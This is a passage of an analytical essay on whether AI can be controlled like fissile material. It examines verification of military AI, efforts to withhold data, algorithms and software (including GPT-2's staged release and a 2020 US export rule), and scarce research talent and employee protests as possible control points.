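The claim that AI comes from civilian research is the only one that fits frontier development at least as well as it fits applications. Private companies and universities were doing the leading research, and DeepMind refused to work with armed forces. An algorithm that tags holiday photographs performs much the same task as one that labels objects in military drone footage, which was the purpose of the Pentagon's Project Maven. Any restriction on what the two have in common will also affect civilian users.

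Commercial incentives also make it harder in practice to keep an AI input from a rival country. Companies want customers abroad, and the prospect of profit encourages their competitors to copy them. A government would have to stop its own firms from selling the input to the rival, and accept the cost.

Yet uranium does not fully pass the separability test either, and governments have accepted the resulting burden on the nuclear industry for decades. AI's civilian origin is a strong reason to expect controls to be expensive and unpopular, but a much weaker reason to think they are impossible.

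Horowitz used the MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone flown by a remote pilot, to illustrate how hard it is to see military software from the outside. An autonomous version would look the same and differ only in its software, so satellite images could not show whether a country had kept a promise to leave humans in charge of its drones. He added that rivals can watch the construction of an aircraft carrier but have no comparable way to measure progress in AI, so they will tend to assume the worst of each other.

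This may be the most serious of the four problems for applications. Hatz lists Geist among several scholars who recognised how hard it would be to verify limits on software. The later article *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests intrusive inspections, or limits on features that outsiders can observe, such as a system's size, weight and payload. A weight limit would be easy to check, but it wouldn't restrict the software that the agreement was meant to control.

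Nuclear inspectors get around a similar difficulty with weapon assembly by monitoring fissile material instead. The AI equivalent would be to inspect development, before anyone installs the finished program in an aircraft. Horowitz's Reaper example suggested that inspection would be difficult, but he also insisted that the computing equipment used for training was physical, though very different from a tank. He did not address whether inspectors could find this equipment or tell what it was computing. They could know that a building was full of computers without knowing whether those computers were training a targeting system or recommending films.

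**Cheap replication.** Suppose that it costs *T* to train a system and *r* to buy the hardware that runs one copy. Then *n* copies cost:

total cost = T + n × r

If *r* is small compared with *T*, almost all the expense comes before the first copy is made. Inspectors can estimate how many bombs a stock of uranium could produce, because each bomb uses up some of it. A record of training inputs could at best indicate how capable a system is, and would not give inspectors an upper limit on the number of copies.

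Once training is over, the objection applies to both applications and frontier models. Controlling a training input might stop someone from creating a system, but it doesn't stop them from using a finished one they have stolen or downloaded. Horowitz named hacking as one way even expensive AI would spread. Of the four claims, this one marks the clearest difference from fissile material, because no improvement in inspection would remove it.

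Other limits could still apply, because a copied program does not come with an airframe or explosives, and an army has to learn how to use it. Horowitz's favourite example was the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918 and at first used it to launch spotter planes for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies turned it into a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. By analogy, a battle management program might be worth little to a force that had not reorganised itself around it. The analogy is less reassuring about the quadcopters in the open letter, since a terrorist who wants to kill one person does not need to reorganise a military force.

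Taken individually, these claims are strong evidence that a treaty on finished AI applications would be hard to define and even harder to verify, which is a narrower conclusion than "too diffuse." They do not establish that frontier development lacks a scarce physical input, because hardly any of the evidence was about frontier development. Hatz observes that early strategic work often concentrated on military AI, and names Geist, Maas, and Allen and Chan. That focus was reasonable for arms control scholars, who usually study weapons. Shulman and Armstrong, who wrote about the development of advanced AI in 2011, also expected verification to be very intrusive, but they did consider researchers and computers.

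The sceptical position persisted after this period. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, still had to answer the objection that a civilian, general-purpose technology is exceptionally hard to control. A more recent AI Frontiers essay, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argues that AI has no excludable input equivalent to plutonium or enriched uranium, but identifies computing power as the closest analogue. This is more specific than the open letter's remark about raw materials.

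### Control without a scarce material

Matthijs Maas, then a doctoral fellow in law at the University of Copenhagen, accepted much of the sceptics' description but disagreed about its implications. By Hatz's account, he agreed that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has so many uses, and he discussed how difficult verification would be. In 2018 he had already argued that nuclear history does not support two common assumptions: that AI arms races are inevitable, and that states will ignore any call for governance that conflicts with their perceived interests.

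Maas's longer paper, *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence* (2019), draws three lessons from that history. The first is that norms, or shared expectations about how a respectable state behaves, can slow or counter proliferation once states build them into institutions such as treaties and agencies. A government that then breaks a norm faces consequences at home and abroad. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and many others have the industry and scientists to build them but have chosen not to. Some of those run their own enrichment plants, so a lack of uranium cannot explain their restraint.

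Maas's second lesson was that even a small "epistemic community" could bring about arms control if it was well organised. Such a community is a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and whom governments come to trust. The nuclear precedent is the group of American strategists and scientists who worked out the theory of arms control around 1960 and discussed it with Soviet colleagues at unofficial meetings, years before the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972. Geist hoped for something similar from Track II diplomacy, although he was more certain that the race had begun. In his essay *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, Amandeep Gill, who had chaired United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, also expected that AI would challenge traditional arms control thinking and that binding norms would eventually be necessary.

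The third lesson is a warning about "normal accidents", which happen when small faults in a complicated system combine faster than its operators can understand them. Maas argued that many military uses of AI would remain prone to such accidents, and that assurances of "meaningful human control" were therefore largely inadequate. This directly challenges the standard in the 2015 open letter. Controlling a scarce input would not solve the problem either, since it limits who can have a weapon but has little effect on how safely the owner operates it.

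It is hard to say how far the nuclear record supports Maas on norms, because norms and material controls developed together. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and also accept inspection of their nuclear material. A government considering breaking that promise must weigh both disapproval and the chance that inspectors will notice missing uranium. Researchers cannot observe how states would have behaved since 1970 with the norm but without inspections.

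Biological weapons offer a cleaner test, with mixed results. Most members of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 seem to have kept to it, as the signatories of the open letter implied when they cited it as a success. But the Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years. The convention has no inspection system, so it gave the Soviet Union's rivals no way to detect the cheating. The norm may well have restrained states that had little wish for such weapons in the first place.

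Maas's case is therefore stronger for slowing the spread of military AI than for reassuring two rivals who distrust each other. Slowing the spread only requires most governments and researchers to hold back, but rivals need evidence about each other, which is hard to get because software is difficult to inspect.

The civilian origin of AI gives his argument some unexpected support, because armed forces depended on commercial companies for talent and technology, so the experts had something to withhold. In April 2018 Google employees urged their leaders to stop work on Project Maven and to promise never to build "warfare technology", Defense One reported that month. Nuclear scientists in a closed government laboratory would have found such a protest much harder to make. But this pressure works only where engineers can refuse in public. Horowitz cited Kania's finding that the Chinese military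 was funding a wide range of AI projects, and that its own research institutes were doing much of the work.

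## Could data, algorithms or software be withheld?

Arms control scholars mostly assessed AI by looking at finished weapons, while other researchers looked at the inputs to AI systems. In 2018 the US government asked the public which AI technologies it should place under export controls. Data, algorithms and software were obvious candidates for restriction because every AI system needs them. But all three are information, and economists had long understood why information is hard to withhold.

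If a laboratory owns a million satellite photographs in which its staff have marked every vehicle, it can give a copy to another laboratory and both can train on the pictures at the same time. Economists call such a good non-rival. By contrast, Sastry and colleagues point out that a chip working for one user cannot do another user's calculations at the same moment. The photographs are also excludable, since the owner can refuse to share them, but only while every copy stays on machines the owner controls. Once somebody posts them online, deleting the original does not stop others from using them.

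Contracts, intellectual property law and criminal law discourage copying, but they work poorly across borders. In the 1970s the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A secret can still be worth keeping if it lasts long enough and rivals have no good substitute.

### Data as the new oil

The investor Kai-Fu Lee, author of *AI Superpowers* (2018), took up the slogan that data is the new oil and added that "China is the new Saudi Arabia". Ryseff (2020) explained in *The United States Can Only Achieve AI Dominance with Its Allies* that many people now thought data mattered more than the elite researchers and faster computers American developers had relied on, and that Chinese experts believed their country's larger population and lax privacy controls gave it a lasting advantage. If they were right, a country rich in data could deny it to rivals,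 as an oil producer can refuse to sell.

Husanjot Chahal, Ryan Fedasiuk and Carrick Flynn disputed the analogy in *Messier than Oil* (2020), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They argued that a country's total output of data reveals little, because data is useful for particular tasks, and thought China's access to commercial data was unlikely to help its military operations much. *The Geopolitics of Data*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the example of civilian traffic data, which would not help a self-driving tank cross ground full of shell holes.

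Chahal and her co-authors thought the advantage in any one application would go to the country that first finished storing, cleaning and labelling the right data. War on the Rocks reported that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, also rejected the oil analogy and compared data to mineral ore. The comparison partly fits uranium, since most of the effort goes into refining the ore. But enriched uranium stays scarce after refining, whereas a thief can copy a labelled dataset onto a portable drive.

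Data is also partly replaceable. With transfer learning, developers train a model on a task with plenty of examples, then adapt it to the task they care about using far fewer. Defense One's *Don't Neglect 'Small-Data' AI* (2023) notes that Chahal and her colleague Helen Toner had recommended this method. Developers can also use few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from a handful of examples, or synthetic data, which a computer generates. *Messier than Oil* is cautious about how well these methods would serve military needs.

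This is a good rebuttal of the idea that one country has a general data advantage, but it is less persuasive as an argument against withholding particular datasets. Recordings of a submarine's engine noise, for example, are valuable because few people have them. In a separate paper, *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Flynn (2020) noted that American munitions rules already covered data for training militarily relevant systems. General language models, by contrast, mostly need enormous amounts of ordinary text, much of which anyone can collect from the web.

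Scarcity has since become a larger concern because the supply of good public text is finite. If it runs short, private collections become more valuable and their owners gain some power to exclude others. Synthetic data reduces that power, since a developer with a strong model and enough compute can produce some of what it cannot buy. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues reported significant investment in such methods. Goldman and Grossman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, still attribute military advantage partly to the ability to collect and process data. None of this makes data much more like uranium, though it may make some private datasets worth guarding more closely.

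### The case for and against secret algorithms

In the mid-2010s, leading developers published most of their algorithms. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom observed that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work in public, and that staff who changed jobs took ideas with them. Allowing publication served the companies' own interests, because talented young researchers want to build a reputation and are harder to hire if they can't publish. A government that wanted to keep algorithms secret would have to overcome that incentive.

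It was also unclear whether secrecy was desirable. The launch of OpenAI had provoked a debate about openness, and in *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) noted that many people feared a concentration of power over artificial general intelligence. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, thought the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Bostrom was more worried that developers would rush. Suppose that making an advanced system safe takes six months after everything else works. A developer with a long lead can wait, but if all its competitors have the same algorithms, a less careful one may finish first.

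Bostrom also concluded that if developers all shared their algorithms, they would differ mainly in their access to computation and data. Compared with a secret breakthrough, he thought computing power was widely distributed, easy to buy and "somewhat possible for governments to control". He was discussing who would gain influence over the future, and he thought it unclear whether hardware or software would be the bottleneck, so the passage resembles an early argument for controlling hardware only in hindsight.

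In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) worked out when publishing research that could be misused helps attackers more than defenders. Attackers gain most when they could not have made the discovery themselves but can apply it once they read about it. Defenders gain when an effective remedy exists and they can spread it easily.

Their examples show how much this varies. Publishing a software flaw informs hackers, but programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building. Publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have been even worse, because a centrifuge design helps a state build a bomb but does not help anyone build a better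 bunker.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse would often be harder to defend against than a software flaw. Criminals had already used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and a software patch cannot stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Detection software might help, but it could require monitoring ordinary calls. They tentatively concluded that publication would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases, leaving aside the wider benefits of open science.

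Shevlane and Dafoe rejected developers' excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and wanted researchers to consider what decision they would like the whole field to make. This is reasonable ethical advice, but it does not give a government a way to stop a single laboratory that disagrees. Secrecy looked more promising for original ideas than for their details, because many groups can rebuild a model from a paper but few could have come up with the idea behind it.

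In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about producing nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone created it. Fischer, Leung and colleagues (2021), in *AI Policy Levers*, thought a similar rule for AI was very unlikely unless security concerns rose substantially, partly because many legal experts would regard it as unconstitutional. The government could also order inventors to keep patent applications secret, but AI researchers often put their work online almost at once. It could invite researchers to submit papers for screening before publication, but few would be likely to volunteer.

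### GPT-2's nine months

OpenAI tried withholding on a small scale in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of four versions. OpenAI feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others or fill social media with abuse. The first version had 124 million parameters, or weights. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI then released versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

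The company used the delay to investigate the risks. It gave four universities and research institutes early access so that they could study how well people and software recognise GPT-2's text, how extremists might use the model and what biases it had. It also monitored public forums, where it found some discussion of misuse but no direct evidence of it. Most of the people discussing misuse seemed to lack the necessary skill, but the company could not rule out that governments or sophisticated criminals were working on ways to misuse the model.

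Before OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, a student at the Technical University of Munich and two master's students at Brown University independently replicated it. The Munich student planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. The Brown students published theirs in August, partly to show that replication was feasible. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy could no longer work, because OpenAI had already described the model and released a small version, and motivated people could reproduce the rest.

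This episode supports both sides of the openness debate. The Munich student's decision suggests that persuasion works on some people, and the team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, also delayed the release of its larger version. But one group that disagrees is enough to end the secrecy. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, argued that the dangers were a reason for openness, because researchers need access to such tools to guard against those dangers.

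The trial provides less evidence about dangerous models. GPT-2 caused little visible harm even after its release, so nobody can tell whether the delay prevented any. It was also small enough for students to recreate. Shevlane and Dafoe noted that published weights are most useful to people who cannot afford the training. Withholding the weights of a far more expensive model could deny such people access for longer, but in large part because they could not afford the compute to train their own.

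Sharing a model with partners risks a leak. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days after the company first offered access on its own servers, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### An export rule for one kind of software

In August 2018 Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, which authorised the Commerce Department to control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. In November the department's Bureau of Industry and Security asked for public comment in *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), which lists 14 categories of technology, including robotics and hypersonics. The AI category gives eleven examples, including neural networks, computer vision, natural language processing and AI chipsets. Controls on everything in that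 category would have covered most of the field.

The Bureau of Industry and Security extended the comment deadline to January 2019 after people asked for more time, and received 245 comments. Leung, Fischer and Dafoe (2019), in *Export Controls in the Age of AI*, argued that export controls work best on large, tangible goods that can leave a country only through certain ports, and on goods that the controlling countries dominate. Software can leave through any internet connection. They pointed to the 1990s, when export controls on encryption products cost American companies hundreds of millions of dollars in sales and still failed to stop the technology from spreading. Their other example is weaker because they partly blame a 1999 law for a fall in America's share of the satellite components market between 1995 and 1999, a period that was nearly over when the law came in.

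Flynn compared general-purpose AI software to a machinist's shop, where people make specialised tools. Companies give this software away because outside programmers improve it for free and new employees arrive already knowing how to use it. An export control would therefore restrict software that its owners want to spread. Programs for one specific application, by contrast, are expensive to develop, and their owners profit by selling them, but Flynn thought existing rules already covered the sensitive ones. Flynn and Leung et al. both made an exception for chipmaking equipment, which they thought governments could control effectively.

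In January 2020 the department did control one kind of AI program, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020). American companies now needed a licence to export it to any country except Canada. Bown (2020), an economist at the Peterson Institute, noted that they had never before needed a special licence to sell satellite imagery software abroad. The rule applies to software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type often used to recognise images, and only if the software meets all four of these conditions:

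1. It has a graphical interface in which the user picks out objects, such as vehicles or houses, to collect examples of what the network should and should not look for.
2. It adjusts the positive examples to reduce differences in scale, colour and rotation.
3. It trains the network on the positive and negative examples.
4. It uses the trained network to find the object in geospatial imagery by matching its rotational pattern.

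A program without a graphical interface would fall outside the definition, even if it met every other criterion. The classification would lapse after a year unless the department renewed it. Visual Compliance's *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2021) records a one-year extension. The government also planned to propose the same control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls.

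Hogan Lovells' *U.S. imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020) observed that the rule did not appear to be directly tied to the 2018 review. Little came of the review in its first years. In March 2021 Fischer and colleagues found that the department had imposed new controls on only a very small number of emerging technologies.

The terms of the review help to explain why. The department promised not to extend its authority to "fundamental research", which excluded many of the published methods AI depends on. Congress had also told it to consider whether other countries were developing a technology, whether controls would hold back American developers and whether they would limit the technology's spread. General AI software does badly on all three points because much of it is already public, which makes a control on it harder to defend than one on a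 single military application.

The software rule is also easier to avoid. Aitel, the founder of a computer security company, pointed out in *We Need a Drastic Rethink on Export Controls for AI* that it contains no numerical threshold. A regulator can allow exports of 15-nanometre chips and forbid 7-nanometre ones, and every company will know which it may export. Aitel thought that only the rule's fourth condition distinguished the controlled software from ordinary machine learning work. The same code could analyse medical scans without a licence, and similar tools were already public. A broad definition would therefore burden the whole industry, while a narrow one would leave rivals with plenty of alternatives.

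### How the intangible inputs score

The table applies the eight tests for an AI counterpart to fissile material. "Software" here means both general libraries and programs for particular applications.

| Test | Data | Algorithms | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Necessary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Hard to substitute | Partly; other data or synthetic data may do | Partly; different methods can reach similar results | No for libraries, partly for applications |
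| 3. Hard to produce | Partly; labelling and secret recordings are costly | Hard to discover, easier to reproduce | Partly; good applications are expensive |
| 4. Excludable | Only while secret | Only while secret | Only if the owner guards it |
| 5. Detectable | No | No | No |
| 6. Countable | Size is, usefulness is not | Barely | No; the 2020 rule had no number |
| 7. Made by few | No | Partly; few groups have the original insights | No |
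| 8. Separable from harmless use | Only some military data | Rarely | Only some applications |

Sastry and colleagues are slightly more generous on countability, rating both data and algorithms medium. They rate both low on detectability. On excludability, they rate data medium and algorithms low. The low rating makes more sense for a government trying to keep an algorithm from a rival state than for a developer protecting its own secrets, which may give it a valuable lead. The government has to secure every laboratory that knows the algorithm, and it cannot stop the rival's own researchers from discovering it.

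Detection is a greater obstacle for a treaty, because inspectors can measure enriched uranium but have no comparable way to show that a country lacks a particular algorithm. Leung and colleagues warned that policymakers who cannot control information may be tempted to restrict the movements and conversations of the people who understand it.

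## Could scarce research talent be a control point?

Restricting the people who understand AI would make sense only if there were few of them and a rival could not quickly train more. In 2017 many employers believed both. Element AI, a Montreal start-up that sold AI software, estimated that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide could build machine learning systems, and the press and recruiters repeated the figure. In Wiblin and Harris's *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (2018), the political scientist Allan Dafoe said that some talk of an AI "arms race" was about a race for talent.

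### How many specialists were there?

In December 2017, the research institute of the Chinese internet company Tencent estimated the global pool of AI talent at about 300,000 people. Chen reported in *China’s AI dreams stymied by shortage of talent* that roughly a third of them were spread across 367 universities. Tencent also thought that fewer than 1,000 people could steer the direction of the field.

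Element AI then revised its estimate of 10,000. That figure had come from a search for people active at academic AI conferences in the previous seven years, according to IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* (2018). For its new count, the company searched LinkedIn for people who had earned a doctorate since 2015, mentioned terms such as "deep learning" and could program in suitable languages. BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration* reports that the company found 22,064 people, of whom 3,074 were looking for work. Without the date limit on the doctorate, the maximum rose to 90,000. Later that year, the Californian company Diffbot used software to search the web for people with machine learning skills and found 720,325, according to Xconomy's *Diffbot’s A.I. Engine Draws Global Map of Machine Learning Expertise*.

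| Counted by | Figure | Whom the figure covers | Where the counters looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element AI, 2017 | Under 10,000 | People active in academic AI research | Conferences over seven years |
| Tencent, 2017 | About 300,000 | Researchers and industry practitioners, including people at universities | A report written with a recruitment website |
| Element AI, 2018 | 22,064 | People with a doctorate since 2015 and coding skills | LinkedIn |
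| Element AI, 2018 | Up to 90,000 | The same, with a doctorate from any year | LinkedIn |
| Diffbot, 2018 | 720,325 | People with machine learning skills | The whole web |
| Element AI, 2019 | 22,400 | Authors of research papers | 21 conferences |
| Element AI, 2019 | Over 36,000 | People who call themselves AI professionals | LinkedIn |

Most of the disagreement is about who counts as a specialist. Element AI's figures of 22,064 in 2018 and 22,400 in 2019 are not comparable, because the first counts doctorates and the second counts conference authors. The company's 2018 estimate for conference authors was about 5,000, but it covered only three conferences, while Element AI (2019) covered 21. VentureBeat (2019) reports growth of 19 per cent in a year on the wider definition, which implies that about 18,800 people would have met it the year before. Most of the increase from 5,000 to 22,400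 therefore came from adding conferences.

The number of self-described AI professionals on LinkedIn rose faster, by 66 per cent in a year. Some of them had surely just learned the skills, but people also add a term to their profiles when employers start paying more for it. Those who counted AI talent also had an interest in the results. IndustryWeek pointed out that Element AI's services would look more attractive to customers who believed they could not hire their own experts. The company's chief executive said he wanted to persuade governments and universities to train more people.

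Later counts included even more kinds of workers. Element AI (2020) added machine learning engineers and data architects, and the European think tank interface has since sorted a sample of 1.6 million people into tiers from non-technical staff to deep learning specialists. The largest count of AI specialists in 2018 was more than 70 times the smallest count in 2017, a far wider gap than in the dispute over the IAEA's significant quantity, and nobody could say what a given number of specialists would be able to build. Unlike a kilogram of uranium-235, which is equally useful to any bomb maker, a researcher is more or less useful depending on their colleagues and equipment.

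### Who gained from migration

MacroPolo, the think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, avoided the problem of estimating a total by studying one narrow group. Its *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) sampled 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading machine learning conference that accepted about a fifth of submissions. MacroPolo recorded where each researcher took their first degree, attended graduate school and worked at the time of the study. It used the first degree as a rough indicator of nationality. The sample leaves out engineers who never publish and anyone in a secret laboratory, but it shows how published researchers move.

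American institutions employed 59 per cent of the sample, Chinese ones 11 per cent and European ones 10 per cent. The American lead depended on immigrants. China had educated 29 per cent of the authors, more than any other country, but over half of those were in the United States. Of the Chinese researchers who had finished graduate school in the United States, 88 per cent had stayed.

One policy conclusion was that the United States should keep the foreign talent it trained. Remco Zwetsloot and colleagues at CSET argued in *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States* (2019) that foreign graduates were an American strength and that a slow, uncertain immigration system put it at risk. CSET also found that, through 2018, nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed AI-related doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years. On this view, a government benefits from scarce talent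 by making its country a place where talented people want to live.

The other approach is denial, and American law already had two ways to attempt it. Under the "deemed export" rule, the law treats a company that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee as exporting it to that employee's country, even if both are in the United States. The company may need a licence before the employee can read a file or join a technical discussion. Like the 2018 review of emerging technologies, the rule leaves out fundamental research, so it matters less for published AI methods than for chipmaking, where companies keep much of their process knowledge secret.

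Visa limits work earlier. In May 2020 Proclamation 10043 barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States if they had ties to institutions that supported "military-civil fusion", China's policy of applying civilian technology to military ends. Zwetsloot and two CSET colleagues estimated in 2021 that it might keep out 3,000 to 5,000 graduate students a year. A consular officer cannot measure what an applicant knows or will learn, so the proclamation relies on the applicant's university, which is a crude substitute. (The chip rules of October 2022 also restricted the help that Americans themselves could give to certain Chinese fabs.)

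MacroPolo used its sample to estimate the effects of harsher measures, assuming that everyone affected would return to the country of their first degree. Cancelling the visas of Chinese students alone would remove 32 per cent of the top-tier AI students in the United States and more than triple the number in China. If the United States expelled all researchers of Chinese origin, it would lose 29 per cent of its top-tier researchers. Its share of the whole sample would fall from 59 to 42 per cent, and China's would rise from 11 to 28 per cent.

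Unlike a supplier that refuses to sell uranium, a country that expels a researcher loses the expertise it wants to withhold and may hand it to a rival. This happened in rocketry with Qian Xuesen, who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. He lost his security clearance in 1950, and the American government restricted his movements for five years before letting him leave for China, where he led the development of ballistic missiles.

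By NeurIPS 2022 the American and Chinese shares had reached 42 and 28 per cent without any mass expulsion. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) reports that the proportion of top-tier researchers educated in China rose from 29 to 47 per cent, and that more of them were working in Chinese industry. The conference also grew from 1,428 papers to 2,671, so the number of researchers at American institutions probably rose even as their share fell. The American share fell mainly because China was producing more researchers, which American visa policy could not prevent.

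Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced the 100 people in the original sample who had come from China and worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones. During those years, many Chinese researchers faced visa delays, and some described customs officers searching their devices.

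However, an average can hide the importance of individual researchers. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, returned after a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University to found Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models. Sheehan and Zhuang rank some of these among the best models that anyone can download. An inspector who accounts for 87 per cent of a uranium stockpile at least knows the most that the missing 13 per cent could do, whereas retaining 87 per cent of a group of researchers gives little indication of what the others will achieve.

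### Skills that papers leave out

The case for controlling people is stronger if they know things that they cannot easily write down, which sociologists call tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, develops this argument in the case of nuclear weapons, using interviews with American bomb designers. The designers relied on judgement built up over years of working beside experienced colleagues and comparing predictions with test explosions. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that if design and testing stopped for long enough, the skill might disappear with its last practitioners, and a later government would have to reinvent part of it even with the documents.

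An American experiment in the 1960s gives some reason for caution about treating scarce expertise as a control point. The weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design in less than three years. But they never had to build it, and much of the tacit knowledge needed to make a bomb concerns manufacture.

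Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found similar obstacles in biology, where raw materials are much easier to get. Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) examines state programmes in the Soviet Union, the United States, Iraq and South Africa, along with the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She argues that skills belong to teams as much as to individuals and are hard to move to a new site. Recruiting one expert or stealing one set of instructions may therefore achieve little. Poor management can also waste skills, for example when secrecy keeps specialists apart and stops them from learning from one another.

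In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp argued from the history of centrifuge programmes that small teams with fairly ordinary engineering skills had built basic machines for enriching uranium, many without substantial foreign help. Foreign help can still save years. Abdul Qadeer Khan, for example, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco before he took centrifuge designs to Pakistan in the 1970s. If Kemp is right, stopping everyone like Khan would only delay a determined state.

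These studies leave AI somewhere in between. Published papers rarely explain everything a team needs to train a large model, such as how to mix the data or when to abandon a failing run. People who have done it can save a new laboratory expensive mistakes. Yet AI researchers learn faster than bomb designers did, because they can try an idea on a small model and see the result the same day, while bomb designers had to wait for a test explosion. The students who reproduced GPT-2 did so without having worked on it at OpenAI.

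Learning to train the largest models takes compute. A team with only a hundred chips can't learn to manage a cluster of 10,000, so part of the apparent shortage of skill may come from a lack of chips to practice on.

Scientists and governments have tried before to limit the spread of dangerous knowledge and skills. Leo Szilard urged colleagues to keep their fission research secret before the Second World War. After the Soviet Union collapsed, other countries feared that its unpaid weapons scientists would sell their services abroad. The United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to create the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which opened in 1994. A sister centre followed in Kyiv. Both gave former weapons scientists grants for civilian research so they could earn a living without emigrating.

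The grants seem to have helped. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, and those with Western grants were less willing to do so. The survey measured intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour. Selecting the right scientists to fund was another problem. In 2007, the US Government Accountability Office reviewed a sample of projects from a related Energy Department programme and found that more than half of the scientists paid through them had never claimed weapons experience.

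This kind of programme would be much harder to apply to AI. The Soviet scientists had worked in known institutes, and their salaries had collapsed, so modest grants made a difference. AI specialists work for companies all over the world and can already command high pay. A government that wanted to pay them to do other work would have to outbid some of the richest companies.

### When researchers withhold their own work

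Scarcity also gives researchers power over their employers. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, analysed this power as bargaining, in which each side's strength depends on how much it can make the other lose by refusing to agree and how well it can bear its own losses. Companies struggled to replace AI specialists, who could easily find other jobs. Even specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind told an interviewer that researchers could "vote with their feet" because there were too few of them.

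The main evidence is the Google employees' protest against Project Maven. Belfield records that 3,000 employees signed the open letter of April 2018. The total later passed 4,000, and several people resigned, according to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026). In June Google said it would not renew the Maven contract, and it published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons. In October it withdrew from bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract.

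Academics had some success as well. In April 2018, 50 researchers said they would boycott all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean university, because of its work with an arms manufacturer. The university soon clarified that it would not develop lethal autonomous weapons. The researchers could apply this pressure across borders and without government licensing.

Belfield described military AI in the United States as a game with three players, in which employees, company managers and the government must all agree before anything changes. That description fits Google in 2018 well but the country as a whole less well, because the government can hire another company whose employees do agree. One firm's employees can therefore block a project only if no other firm can do the work. Project Maven, for example, continued with other contractors, including Palantir.

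Researchers also object to some uses of AI much more than others. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of machine learning researchers published in 2021, shows *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) respondents' likely reactions if their own organisation took on different kinds of military or intelligence work:

| Type of work | Respondents | Would avoid working on the project | Would join a public protest |
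|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 306 | 55% | 29% |
| Surveillance | 289 | 29% | 13% |
| Logistics | 281 | 10% | 3% |

A company needs only enough willing people to staff a team, and even for lethal weapons, the least popular category, 45 per cent of respondents did not say they would avoid the project. Nearly all would keep working on a logistics project.

Belfield did not expect the researchers' advantage to be permanent. Universities were enrolling more students, and a doctorate in machine learning takes about four years in Britain and six in the United States, so he foresaw a larger supply of researchers in the 2020s, though demand might grow just as fast. He was also unsure whether the newcomers would share the outlook of a community whose members had met for years at the same small conferences.

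Employers and their customers learned from the protests too. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* describes Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon hold with the Israeli government. Its terms guaranteed continuity of service and protection from external pressure, and it has survived years of protest. In 2025 Google dropped the pledge on weapons from its AI principles. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner describes how he tried from inside the company to stop a Google deal with the Pentagon. Google signed it anyway. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that engineer Sofia Liguori had also left, over the company's military contracts.

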